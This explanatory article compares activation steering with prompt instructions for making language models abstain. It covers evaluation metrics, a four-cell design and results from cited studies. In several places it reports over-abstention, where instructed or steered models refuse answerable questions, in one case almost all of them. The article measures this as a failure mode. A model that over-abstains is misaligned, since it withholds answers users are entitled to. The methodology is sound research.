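# Does steering a language model to abstain do more than asking it to? Instruction baselines for steering-induced abstention

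## Two ways to make a model abstain

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. It often answers whatever it is asked, including questions about people, places and books that do not exist. A model abstains when it withholds an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by choosing an option marked "unanswerable" in a multiple-choice test. Developers want models to abstain more often where a confident false answer would do more damage than no answer.

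A developer can get a finished model to abstain in two ways without further training. One is to write an instruction into the model's prompt. The other is activation steering, which adds a vector of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs. An instruction takes a minute to write and works on any model. Steering requires labelled examples, some tuning, and access to the model's internals, so it is worth knowing whether it does anything that an instruction does not.

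### Abstention, hedging and the reasons for them

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and "partial abstention", where a model declines and then guesses anyway. A comparison between asking and steering needs a narrower definition that excludes hedging, which is giving an answer while expressing doubt about it, such as "Probably Jane Austen, though I'm not certain." A reply that begins with "I can't answer that" and ends with a guess is also a hedge, because the user has received an answer. If a scorer counts hedges as abstentions, an instruction that only makes the model sound cautious will get credit for answers it never withheld.

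A model can abstain without sounding unsure. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, count a response as "knowledge abstention" if it gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the premise. "There is no such novel" counts even when the model says it firmly, because it rejects the premise.

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three groups, and with one adjustment they are these:

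- **An unclear question.** "When did the film *Dune* come out?" has at least two right answers, 1984 and 2021.
- **Missing knowledge or evidence.** The question concerns something the model never learned, or something that the document or photograph in front of it does not show.
- **A harmful request.** The model could answer, but should not.

Wen and colleagues classify insufficient context as a query-related reason to abstain, but it fits better with missing knowledge, since in both cases the model has no basis for a correct answer. Refusing a harmful request is different, although the refusal ("I can't help with that") can be worded much like an abstention for lack of evidence. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering for abstention in models that take images as well as text, also distinguishes safety refusals, which respond to harm, from evidence-based abstentions,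 which respond to a lack of support. Success at steering one is at most weak evidence that steering will work for the other.

Any method that makes a model abstain can also make it over-abstain, that is, abstain on questions it could and should have answered.

### Asking: the system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message to describe how the model should respond. Chat models are trained to adapt to it. To make the model abstain, the developer might write, "If you do not know the answer, reply 'I don't know'. Do not guess." The network processes those tokens along with the question, and they influence the answer as any earlier text influences later text.

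A neutral prompt contains no instruction about abstaining or doubt. The instruction baseline is the same unsteered model with such an instruction added.

### Steering, step by step

A language model passes each token of a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token's current state is a list of numbers called its activation. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, each activation has 2,560 numbers. Steering changes these numbers directly. The most common method has four steps.

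1. Collect two sets of prompts, one that the model should answer and one that it should not. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", a book that does not exist.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record the activation h at one chosen layer, commonly at the prompt's last token.
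3. Average the activations within each set and subtract one mean from the other. The result is the steering vector:

   v = mean(h, should not answer) − mean(h, should answer)

4. At run time, add a multiple of v to the activation at that layer:

   h' = h + αv

The steering strength α moves the model towards abstaining when it is positive and away from abstaining when it is negative, while α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with means of (3, 1) for the unanswerable prompts and (1, 2) for the answerable ones, then v would be (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

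Subtraction works because it roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the language, the question form and a focus on novels. But any unintended difference between the sets also stays in v. If the unanswerable questions happen to be longer, for example, v partly encodes length.

Another problem is that the recipe sorts prompts by what the model should do, which may not be what it does. Hasanov and colleagues therefore keep only the unanswerable examples on which the unsteered model chose "Unanswerable" and the answerable examples it got right.

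Researchers also differ on where to add the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds it at every token after the user's prompt. Hasanov and colleagues add it only to the prompt's tokens. In either case, the strength needs to be chosen carefully. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers reduced the quality of the text in open-ended answers, so they limited the range they used.

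**SAE features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which a person can often name. Each feature has its own direction d, so a researcher can add αd instead of αv.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a feature of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It is active almost only on names of players, films, cities and songs about which the model cannot recall facts. When they added the feature's direction to the chat version of the model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. They used a large steering strength, about twice the length (norm) of the activation being steered. Che and Li later reproduced the strong effect, but found that abstention barely changed when they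 set the feature to values it takes on ordinary inputs. The feature can therefore force abstention, but it may have little to do with how the model normally abstains. It is also unclear whether features make better steering vectors than mean differences do. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports no clear advantage for SAE-based steering in comparable settings.

**Gates.** A fixed αv lands on every question alike. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation of adding a mean-difference vector: the addition takes no account of how much of the behaviour the model already shows. A gate is a remedy. It is a number g between 0 and 1, computed from the model's own state on the current question, that scales the push:

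h' = h + gαv

Steering then acts mainly where the model's internal state already suggests doubt. Hasanov and colleagues average the activity of a few abstention features at the prompt's last token and pass the result through an S-shaped curve to get g, the factor that scales the steering. The curve is centred midway between the typical readings for prompts the model should answer and prompts it should decline. Their formula gives g ≈ 0.88 at the average reading for unanswerable examples and g ≈ 0.12 at the average for answerable ones, so a typical answerable question still receives about an eighth of the full steering.

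### One question, three set-ups

Take the question about *Starlight Reverie* and put it to one model in three conditions.

With a neutral prompt and no steering, the model may answer with a false name and date, such as the wrong novelist and year of publication, because similar questions in its training data usually led to a name. It may also abstain without being asked to, since developers train many chat models to do so. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered Gemma 2 declined some of the questions about unknown entities.

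The instructed model has the same weights and receives the same question, preceded by the sentence about not guessing. Suppose it replies that it does not know of a novel by that title.

The developer gives the steered model the neutral prompt again and adds αv to its activation at the chosen layer. This shifts the activation towards the average state for questions about things that do not exist. If this model also replies that it does not know of the novel, the two replies may match word for word, and a reader could not tell from the output alone which method produced which reply.

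*Pride and Prejudice* is the harder test. The plain model answers "Jane Austen". Without a gate, the steered model receives the same push as before, and a large enough α makes it decline this question too. When Ferrando and colleagues steered a model with the unknown-entity feature, it refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. An overly strong instruction can fail in the same way. We therefore learn little about either method from a reply to the invented title alone.

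### What a rise in abstention leaves open

Steering experiments often compare the steered model with the plain model. If the steered model abstains more on unanswerable questions, the vector has had an effect. But this comparison does not show that steering works better than asking the model to abstain. The plain model may have a low abstention rate only because it was not asked to abstain, and one sentence in the system prompt might have raised that rate just as much.

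To find out whether steering does more than an instruction, an experimenter has to run the instructed model on the same questions as the steered one, and preferably add a fourth condition that combines the instruction and the vector. The results may show that steering alone does no better than the instruction and adds nothing when combined with it, that steering does better than the instruction, or that the two together do better than either.

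None of these is far-fetched. Panickssery and colleagues ran all four conditions on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open chat model from Meta, for seven behaviours. Their instruction told the model to show the behaviour in question, and their score is the average probability that the model gave to the matching answer over 50 multiple-choice questions. Three of the seven look like this:

| Behaviour | Neither | Instruction | Steering | Both |
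|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller gain now) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

For refusal, the instruction had a larger effect than the vector, and adding the vector to the instruction brought no gain. With 50 questions, the drop from 0.95 to 0.92 is too small to call a loss. For hallucination, the instruction had no effect by itself, while the vector worked alone and worked better with the instruction. For myopic reward, each helped alone, and the two together helped much more. Without the instructed conditions, steering would have looked like a success in all three rows.

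We can conclude little about abstention from these numbers. A higher score means the model showed more of a behaviour, not that it did so on the right questions, and hallucination is close to the opposite of abstaining. Panickssery and colleagues also concede that prompting alone might have achieved more with more work on the prompts. They count this in steering's favour, because the vector needs no hand-tuned wording, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust a narrow win over an untuned prompt.

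A random-vector control is worth running, but it cannot replace the instructed model as a baseline. The experimenter adds a vector of the same size as v that points in an arbitrary direction. If any disturbance that large made the model decline, the random vector would too, and the careful construction of v would be unnecessary. Ferrando and colleagues checked for this by steering with 10 random features at the same layer and strength, and Itai and colleagues saw no systematic change from random directions.

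That result rules out the explanation that the model abstains merely because adding a vector disturbs it. It doesn't show how often the model would abstain if asked to. Suppose that on 100 unanswerable questions the plain model abstains 30 times, the model with a random vector 31 times, and the steered model 90 times. The direction of v clearly matters, but the instructed model might abstain 60 times or 95 times, and we couldn't tell which from these counts.

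## Measuring whether steering adds anything

Suppose the experimenter now runs the instructed model on the same 100 unanswerable questions, and it abstains on 90, as often as the steered model did. We can conclude little from this tie until we know how both models respond to questions they could have answered, because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything would abstain on all 100 and score higher than either.

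### Rates and scores

An experiment therefore needs answerable questions too, and a rate for each kind:

- **U**, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, is the share of them on which the model abstains.
- **O**, the over-abstention rate, is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

Together they make up the model's operating point. Abstaining on everything gives U = 100% and O = 100%.

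O is easy to overstate. A trivia question may have a known answer that the model never learned, and then "I don't know" is the right reply but still counts toward O. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own test questions, which all have reference answers that the model may not reliably produce. It is cleaner to compute O only on questions that the plain model gets right.

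A model that doesn't abstain can still be wrong, so accuracy must be measured separately. If a model abstains on 15 of 100 answerable questions, gets 20 wrong and 65 right, then O is 15% and its accuracy on answerable questions is 65%. On unanswerable questions, accuracy equals U.

Averaging over all questions hides the trade between the two, because the average depends on the mix. On a test where 80% of the questions are unanswerable, abstaining on everything earns 80%. The harmonic mean, which Hasanov and colleagues use, avoids this. For accuracy a on answerable questions and b on unanswerable ones,

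HM = 2ab/(a + b)

Accuracies of 60% and 60% give a harmonic mean (HM) of 60, while 25% and 95%, which have the same ordinary average, give about 40. A model that abstains on every question gets an HM of 0.

HM still doesn't show whether the model is responding to the missing evidence or to something else, such as the topic, but paired tests can. MM-UPD, one of the benchmarks that Hasanov and colleagues use, contains a solvable and an unsolvable version of each question about an image. Dual accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model might abstain on every question about medical scans and answer every other question, getting the solvable ones right. If scans make up half of the pairs, it has 50% accuracy on both solvable and unsolvable questions and an HM of 50, but its dual accuracy is 0 because it never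 treats the two versions of a question differently.

### Discrimination and willingness to abstain

Results like the invented one below often seem to favor steering. "Correct decisions" means abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering answerable ones, even if the answer is wrong.

| | U | O | HM of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 90% | 40% | 72.0 |
| Steering | 70% | 15% | 76.8 |

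Steering scores almost five points higher. But the instructed model abstains more often on both kinds of question, and it might have matched the steered model if the instruction had been milder.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates these two things. It treats each question as producing some amount of evidence for abstaining. Unanswerable questions produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the model abstains whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) defines sensitivity, d′, as the standardised distance between the means of the two distributions, and the criterion, c, as the location of the threshold. In terms of abstention:

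d′ = z(U) − z(O)

c = −½[z(U) + z(O)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of question better, and a model that abstains equally often on both has a d′ of 0. A lower c means a stronger tendency to abstain.

The instruction gives d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.53, and steering gives d′ = 0.52 − (−1.04) ≈ 1.56. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of each figure would be about 0.2, so the difference is negligible. But the criterion goes from −0.51 to +0.26, so steering has mostly moved the operating point. If the instructed model kept its d′ but became reluctant enough to abstain that O fell to 15%, it would abstain on about 69% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 70% for the steered model.

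*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in real models making a related decision, whether to act (for instance by calling a software tool) or hold back. On one benchmark, two small models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The first rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the second called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show that the two models need opposite corrections.

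There is some evidence that instructions mainly move the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gave 13 models eight families of system prompt at three levels of clarity and measured how often the models refused safe and unsafe requests. As the prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a rule for uncertain cases, the criterion c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while discriminability d′ did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The family of prompt did affect d′ a little, but prompts to answer only when the evidence supported it gave a lower d′ (2.25) than prompts to answer directly (2.46). The study tested refusal of harmful requests, so its results may not carry over to questions a model can't answer, but they suggest that a clearer instruction can increase abstention without improving judgement.

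Steering may also shift the criterion, c, while leaving sensitivity, d′, largely unchanged. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards calling a tool. On one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, the call rate rose from 37% to 55% and c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, but accuracy fell by about three points. The selection rule partly guaranteed that sensitivity would change little, since it only allowed strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. In a separate, more convincing check, the strength was chosen for the best accuracy on half of the paper's own test questions. On the other half, d′ still changed by only a few hundredths for the two models tested.

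### One operating point or the whole curve

The step from 40% to 15% over-abstention in the example used an assumption: that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of question. If it does, all the operating points with a given d′ lie on one curve,

U = Φ[z(O) + d′]

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a rate. This is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Plotted as z(U) against z(O), it is a straight line with a slope of 1.

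Dong and colleagues fitted slopes from 0.80 to 1.42 for a single model, Qwen3-8B, on five benchmarks, with acting rather than abstaining as the response. Within that range, the slope determines whether steering beats the instruction in the invented example. If the instruction's line had a slope of 1.4, bringing O down to 15% would leave U at 57%, and steering's 70% would be a real improvement. With a slope of 0.8, U would be 74%, and steering would be worse than the instruction.

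A single-point d′ can also rise when discrimination hasn't improved. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy a steered version of itself, its d′ on one benchmark rose by 0.72, but its area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by 0.012. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example with a right response scores higher than one with a wrong response, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. The apparent gain in d′ came from moving to a different point on a curve whose slope wasn't 1.

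*LLMs as Signal Detectors* gives a version of d′ for unequal spreads:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [s·z(U) − z(O)]

where s is the slope. But one operating point can't reveal s, so the experimenter needs several. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a further problem, because z is infinite there. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a common correction, which adds half an abstention to the count and one question to the total. Abstaining on 50 out of 50 then gives z ≈ 2.33, and 500 out of 500 gives z ≈ 3.09, so near-perfect d′ values depend partly on the size of the test.

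There are two sound ways to compare the methods. One is to tune both to the same over-abstention rate and compare U. This is right when the application limits over-abstention, for example when a help desk can tolerate losing one good answer in ten. It needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, because the experimenter measures both methods at that limit. But the result applies only near that rate, since one method may be better at 10% over-abstention and worse at 30%.

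The other option is to compare whole curves. This suits a claim that one method discriminates better in general, or a case where nobody has decided how much over-abstention is acceptable. AUC condenses a curve into one number, but it gives weight to regions no developer would use, such as O = 70%. If the curves cross, they are more informative than their areas.

Steering produces a curve as α varies, while an instruction gives only a few points, one for each wording. When the model chooses from fixed options, we can get the rest by adding a constant to the score (logit) of the "unanswerable" option and varying the constant. Hasanov and colleagues include this logit bias as a control. It is a demanding control because it moves the threshold without using any information about the question. When Dong and colleagues chose the direction and size of the push from 50 labelled examples per benchmark,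 a constant added to the answer token's logit did as well as steering the activations in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Calibrated abstention and the cost of a mistake

U and O treat all answerable questions the same, even though a model may have a 95% chance of answering one correctly and a 20% chance of answering another correctly. Calibrated abstention means that the model abstains more often as its chance of answering correctly falls, and that a stated penalty for wrong answers determines how low that chance must be before it abstains.

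Terven and colleagues state the cost as a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so the model should answer only when p is greater than τ. With τ = 0.5, it should answer a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right. With τ = 0.85, a mistake costs 0.85 and a correct answer earns only 0.15, so it should abstain on the same question.

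An experimenter can test this by asking the plain model each question many times and grouping the questions by how often it answers correctly. A well-calibrated method makes the model abstain often on questions it usually gets wrong and rarely on those it usually gets right. A steering vector that affects every question equally may raise abstention in every group.

The penalty for errors can also reverse a ranking based on HM. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, with 100 questions of each kind, every answer to an answerable question is correct.

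| | Correct answers | Mistakes | Score at τ = 0.5 | Score at τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 60 | 10 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Steering | 85 | 30 | 27.5 | −12.75 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering does better only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.25 times the reward for a correct one. At τ = 0.85, the steered model does worse than one that always abstains.

A risk-coverage curve shows the same tradeoff without fixing τ in advance. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the experimenter ranks the questions by the model's confidence, accepts answers from most to least confident, and plots risk against coverage. A lower curve is better. In the example, the instruction has 35% coverage and 14% risk, while steering has about 58% coverage and 26% risk.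 Neither is better on both measures, as we'd expect from two points on much the same curve. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined because it gives no answers.

Terven and colleagues provide a contrast, though without steering or an abstention instruction. They trained a separate selector to judge whether Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions were correct, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. Averaged over two values of τ, coverage was 30.9% with the selector and 20.2% with the filter, and the error rate among the answers was 14.5% and 23.0% respectively. This is good evidence that the selector better separates correct answers from incorrect ones, since changing the threshold normally improves either coverage or the error rate at the expense of the other. On a second dataset, the selector still beat the filter but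 scored below always abstaining.

### The four-cell design

Any of these scores can go into a design with four cells, which cross the prompt with the steering:

| | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | plain model | steered model |
| Instructed prompt | instructed model | instructed and steered model |

Comparing the steered model with the instructed one tests whether steering could replace the instruction. To find out whether it adds anything, we need the bottom row:

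gain over the instruction = score(instructed and steered) − score(instructed)

The interaction compares this with what the vector does under a neutral prompt:

interaction = gain over the instruction − [score(steered) − score(plain)]

A negative interaction means that the vector and the instruction partly do the same job. It doesn't mean that steering is useless, as the scores from Panickssery and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment illustrate:

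| Behaviour | Gain under a neutral prompt | Gain over the instruction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | +0.24 | +0.35 | +0.11 |
| Myopic reward | +0.17 | +0.13 | −0.04 |

For myopic reward, steering clearly adds to the instruction even though the interaction is slightly negative. The middle column matters most for a developer who already plans to write an instruction.

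Ceiling effects make the interaction between steering and the instruction harder to interpret. Suppose steering raises abstention from 50% to 84% under a neutral prompt and from 84% to 98% under the instruction. The second gain is 20 percentage points smaller, but both gains are about 1 on the z scale, so the vector may have had the same underlying effect in both cases.

The choice of score matters even more. If the score is U alone, a vector that makes the model abstain on everything will show a large gain over almost any instruction. Using HM, the score at a stated τ, or U at a fixed O prevents this.

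### A direction that detects well and steers badly

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT passages with questions from four datasets. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage. They built mean-difference vectors at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that most raised the probability of the first token of "unanswerable". This increase was averaged over a validation set containing both kinds of question, so a vector scored higher if it pushed the model towards abstaining, whether or not the passage had the answer.

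Their prompt tells the model to check whether the passage can answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it can't. The steered runs use this prompt too. At α = 0, the model has the instruction but no steering, so any change from that baseline is what steering adds to the instruction.

The instruction alone raised U from about 38% with the standard prompt to about 64%, averaged over both models and all four datasets. But it could also make a model abstain too much. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama's U rose from 69% to 89%, but the published F1 scores, which penalise both kinds of error, imply that O also rose, from about 17% to about 48%.

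Adding the vector took abstention much further:

| Condition | Mean U | Mean O | d′ from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% | 1.19 |
| Instruction, α = 0 | about 64% | about 14% | 1.45 |
| Instruction, α = 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.19 |

The comparison is rough because the two steered rows come from validation questions and the middle row from test questions, and because O is calculated from the reported abstention rates and F1 scores. But these problems are unlikely to explain changes this large. At α = 2, U is about 33 points higher than with the instruction alone, while O is about 81 points higher. The HM of correct decisions falls from about 73 to about 9.

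Lavi and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the direction influences abstention, which it does. They weren't looking for the most useful steering strength, and a smaller α might do better than either end of the range. They also didn't steer the model under a neutral prompt, so one of the four cells is empty.

The same direction was nevertheless a good detector. To use it that way, Lavi and colleagues leave the activation h unchanged and measure how far it lies along the direction:

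score = h · v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If the score passes a threshold, they classify the question as unanswerable. The AUC on validation questions was between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the model and dataset.

These results are compatible because adding αv̂ raises the score of every question by the same amount:

(h + αv̂) · v̂ = h · v̂ + α

Suppose an unanswerable question scores 0.9, an answerable one scores 0.1, and the model abstains above 1. Adding 0.5 gives 1.4 and 0.6, so the model abstains only on the first. Adding 2 gives 2.9 and 2.1, and it abstains on both. The gap between the questions is still 0.8, and a detector with a suitable threshold could still tell them apart, but the model's own threshold hasn't moved. (A real model's decision depends on more than this one score, so the sum is only a sketch.)

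The right threshold also varies between datasets. The Llama detector, using a direction and threshold from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions and 84% of its answerable ones. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold on MuSiQue validation questions, keeping the same direction, it flagged 77% and 23%. A fixed steering strength could similarly make a model abstain too often when the questions change.

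The direction reached an average F1 of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma when used as a detector on the dataset it came from. The instructed models' own replies averaged about 72 and 76. The detector used labelled examples, but its scores came from the activations of the same instructed models, so those activations contained information about answerability that the replies didn't fully use. A gate can use that information to decide when to steer, whereas adding the same αv̂ for every question doesn't use it.

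## Writing an instruction that is a fair opponent

A steering vector's gain over an instruction depends on which instruction the experimenter wrote, and almost any vector will appear to improve on a poor one. For example, Lavi and colleagues' instruction made Llama over-abstain so much on MuSiQue that even a mediocre vector could beat it there.

### How an instruction ends up weak

An instruction baseline can be unfair if the experimenter writes a single sentence and never tests it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, gives an extreme example. OLMo 3 7B Instruct was given two paraphrases of a rule to abstain unless it was at least 75% likely to be right. It answered 2% of 500 factual questions with the first paraphrase and 93% with the second. The first spelled out the reply "I don't know" and listed the points for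 each outcome, while the second ended with "Otherwise, abstain." An experimenter who had tried only one of them would have badly misjudged what asking can do.

An instruction can also call for caution without telling the model to answer the questions it can. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told Llama 3 8B Instruct to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know the answer, and the share of questions it answered fell from 96% to 0.2%. A steered model could beat this baseline on the harmonic mean just by answering some of the easy questions.

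The third problem is an output format that conflicts with abstaining. If a multiple-choice prompt requires one letter from A to D, the model can't also follow an instruction to say "I don't know". A format instruction can also reduce abstention without mentioning it. Under Moon's standard wording of the 75% rule, OLMo 3 answered 38% of questions, but it answered 97% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

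### A ladder of instructions

The example instructions below run from weak to strong, in the sense that each gives the model more to go on.

1. **Permission.** "You may say 'I don't know'." Abstaining is now an available reply, but the model has no guidance on when to use it.
2. **A conditional rule.** "If you do not know the answer, reply 'I don't know'. Do not guess." This states a condition, but a model that abstains at the slightest doubt also complies.
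3. **A rule for both cases.** "If you know the answer, give it, even if the question is obscure. Reply 'I don't know' only if you do not know it." For questions about a document, the first sentence would be "If the passage states or implies the answer, give it."
4. **A scoring rule.** "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and 'I don't know' earns 0 points. Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right."
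5. **Examples of both kinds.** The prompt now includes solved cases, such as the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with the reply "Jane Austen" and the one about *Starlight Reverie* with the reply "I don't know". The two kinds should match in length and topic, as should the two sets of prompts behind a steering vector.
6. **Examples with reasoning.** Each solved case also gives a short reason before the reply, such as "I know of no novel with this title." The model then writes a reason of its own before it decides. The scorer should look only at the final reply.

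More guidance doesn't guarantee better results. Averaged over 12 open models, Moon's conditional rule produced 55% abstention, while a scoring rule with a 75% threshold produced only 20%. The ladder is a list of candidates to test, and the last one isn't necessarily the strongest.

### The threshold behind a scoring rule

The scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use starts from a threshold and sets the points to match. A prompt can also state the points directly, and the threshold then follows from them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right should answer when its expected score is above 0:

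p − (1 − p)c > 0

which rearranges to

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. A threshold of t requires c = t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points.

The numbers in a prompt are worth checking for consistency. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt, but according to Moon, their 2025 preprint paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That penalty implies a threshold of 67%.

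Some prompts also award g points for abstaining, which changes the threshold to (c + g)/(1 + c). The main prompt in I-CALM gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right.

### How much instructions change abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains the widest test of an abstention instruction. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, with reasons for abstaining that include false premises, missing context and facts that have changed since the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should not answer. It raised recall, their name for U, in both standard models and reasoning models (those trained to write out a chain of reasoning first). Precision, the share of abstentions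 that were appropriate, did not fall significantly.

That is good evidence that asking works across many kinds of question, but stable precision doesn't rule out a rise in over-abstention. Suppose a test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and an instruction raises U from 50% to 75% and O from 5% to 10%. Over-abstention doubles, but precision falls only from 91% to 88%. The scoring also favors instructions, because Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply with caveats or a partial answer as an abstention. Some of the rise in abstention may therefore be hedging. The language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

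They doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem, which they see as a failure to reason about uncertainty. In a separate test, reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. So the last step of the ladder, which gets a model to write down its doubts, doesn't ensure that the model will act on them.

Zong and colleagues allow a closer look at which questions a model withholds. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and places. All of them have answers, so abstaining is right only when the model would have been wrong. To find out, the prompts told the model to add its best guess after any "I don't know". The guess served only to check the decision to abstain. (Anyone who borrows these prompts should remove that line or hide the guess from the user, since otherwise the reply is a hedge.)

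Their full prompt, called I-CALM, combines the payoffs given above, a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, and five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The table compares it with their plain conditional rule. U is the abstention rate on questions where the model's answer or guess was wrong, and O is the rate on questions where it was right.

| Model | Instruction | Answered | Accuracy of answers | U | O |
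|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain rule | 29.0% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain rule | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Plain rule | 0.2% | 87.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% |

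(The paper's appendix lists the first model under an identifier for GPT-5.5, so its name is uncertain.)

The same plain sentence had very different effects on the three models. It was a reasonable baseline on Gemini, where the much longer prompt did only slightly better, and useless on Llama. Experimenters therefore need to test an instruction on the model they plan to steer, even if another researcher found it effective on a different model.

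On GPT-5 mini, the two prompts differ mainly in how readily the model abstains. Calculated from the rates, d′ is about 1.1 for the plain rule and 1.2 for I-CALM, while the criterion moves from about −0.6 to +0.3. On Gemini, d′ rises from about 0.9 to 1.2, so the longer prompt seems to make the model a little better at choosing when to abstain.

Zong and colleagues judge the prompts by U − O, and I-CALM scores best on all three models. Scoring by the payoffs stated in the prompt gives a different result. With a threshold of 70%, answers earn more than abstentions only if over 70% of them are right, and I-CALM's answers are less accurate than that on every model. On GPT-5 mini it earns about 0.34 points per question, compared with 0.45 for the plain rule and 0.40 for abstaining every time. Which instruction is the stronger opponent depends on the score, so the experimenter has to choose the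 score first.

Removing parts of the prompt also changed how often GPT-5 mini answered. It answered 56% of questions with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles, and 25% without the request to state its confidence. Each removal lowered U − O, from 0.44 to between 0.30 and 0.38. Zong and colleagues take this as a sign that all three parts help the model abstain on the right questions. They may be right, but U − O also falls when a model starts abstaining very often or very rarely, even if its d′ stays the same.

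### Whether models follow the stated threshold

If a model understood a scoring rule and knew its own chances of being right, it would abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon tested this with 12 versions of four open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), taken from three stages of their training. The test used 500 questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and said that an abstention would earn t, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In half of the conditions Moon added a format line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

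| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the format line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the format line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

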